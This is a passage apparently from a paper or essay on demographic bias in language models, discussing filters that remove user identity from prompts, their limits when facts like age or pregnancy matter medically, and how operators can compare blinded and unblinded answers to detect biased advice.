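A model that nearly always decides that differences matter will tend to score well on difference awareness, so some of the improvement may come from giving that answer too often. Correcting the first decision also had little effect on the final answers on two of the four datasets. The 98.8% agreement that Zhang, Chen and colleagues found is more encouraging, but they measured it on general factual questions, where the user's identity rarely matters, so it is weak evidence of how often a filter would delete a medically important fact.

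Even a perfect filter cannot always separate a relevant fact from group membership. When an answer depends on a user's pregnancy, the prompt must also reveal the user's sex. When a prompt includes a user's age so that the model can advise on a dose, age may also affect the rest of the advice. Kearney and colleagues found that models were less likely to tell older users to see a doctor, and a filter that kept age for dosing would leave that difference in place.

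An operator could use a blinded copy to check the full answer, for example by asking for medical advice once with the user's age and once without it. A lower dose for an older patient may have a good medical reason. But if the answer given with the age also left out the advice to see a doctor, the operator would know that age had caused the change and could ask whether anything justified it.
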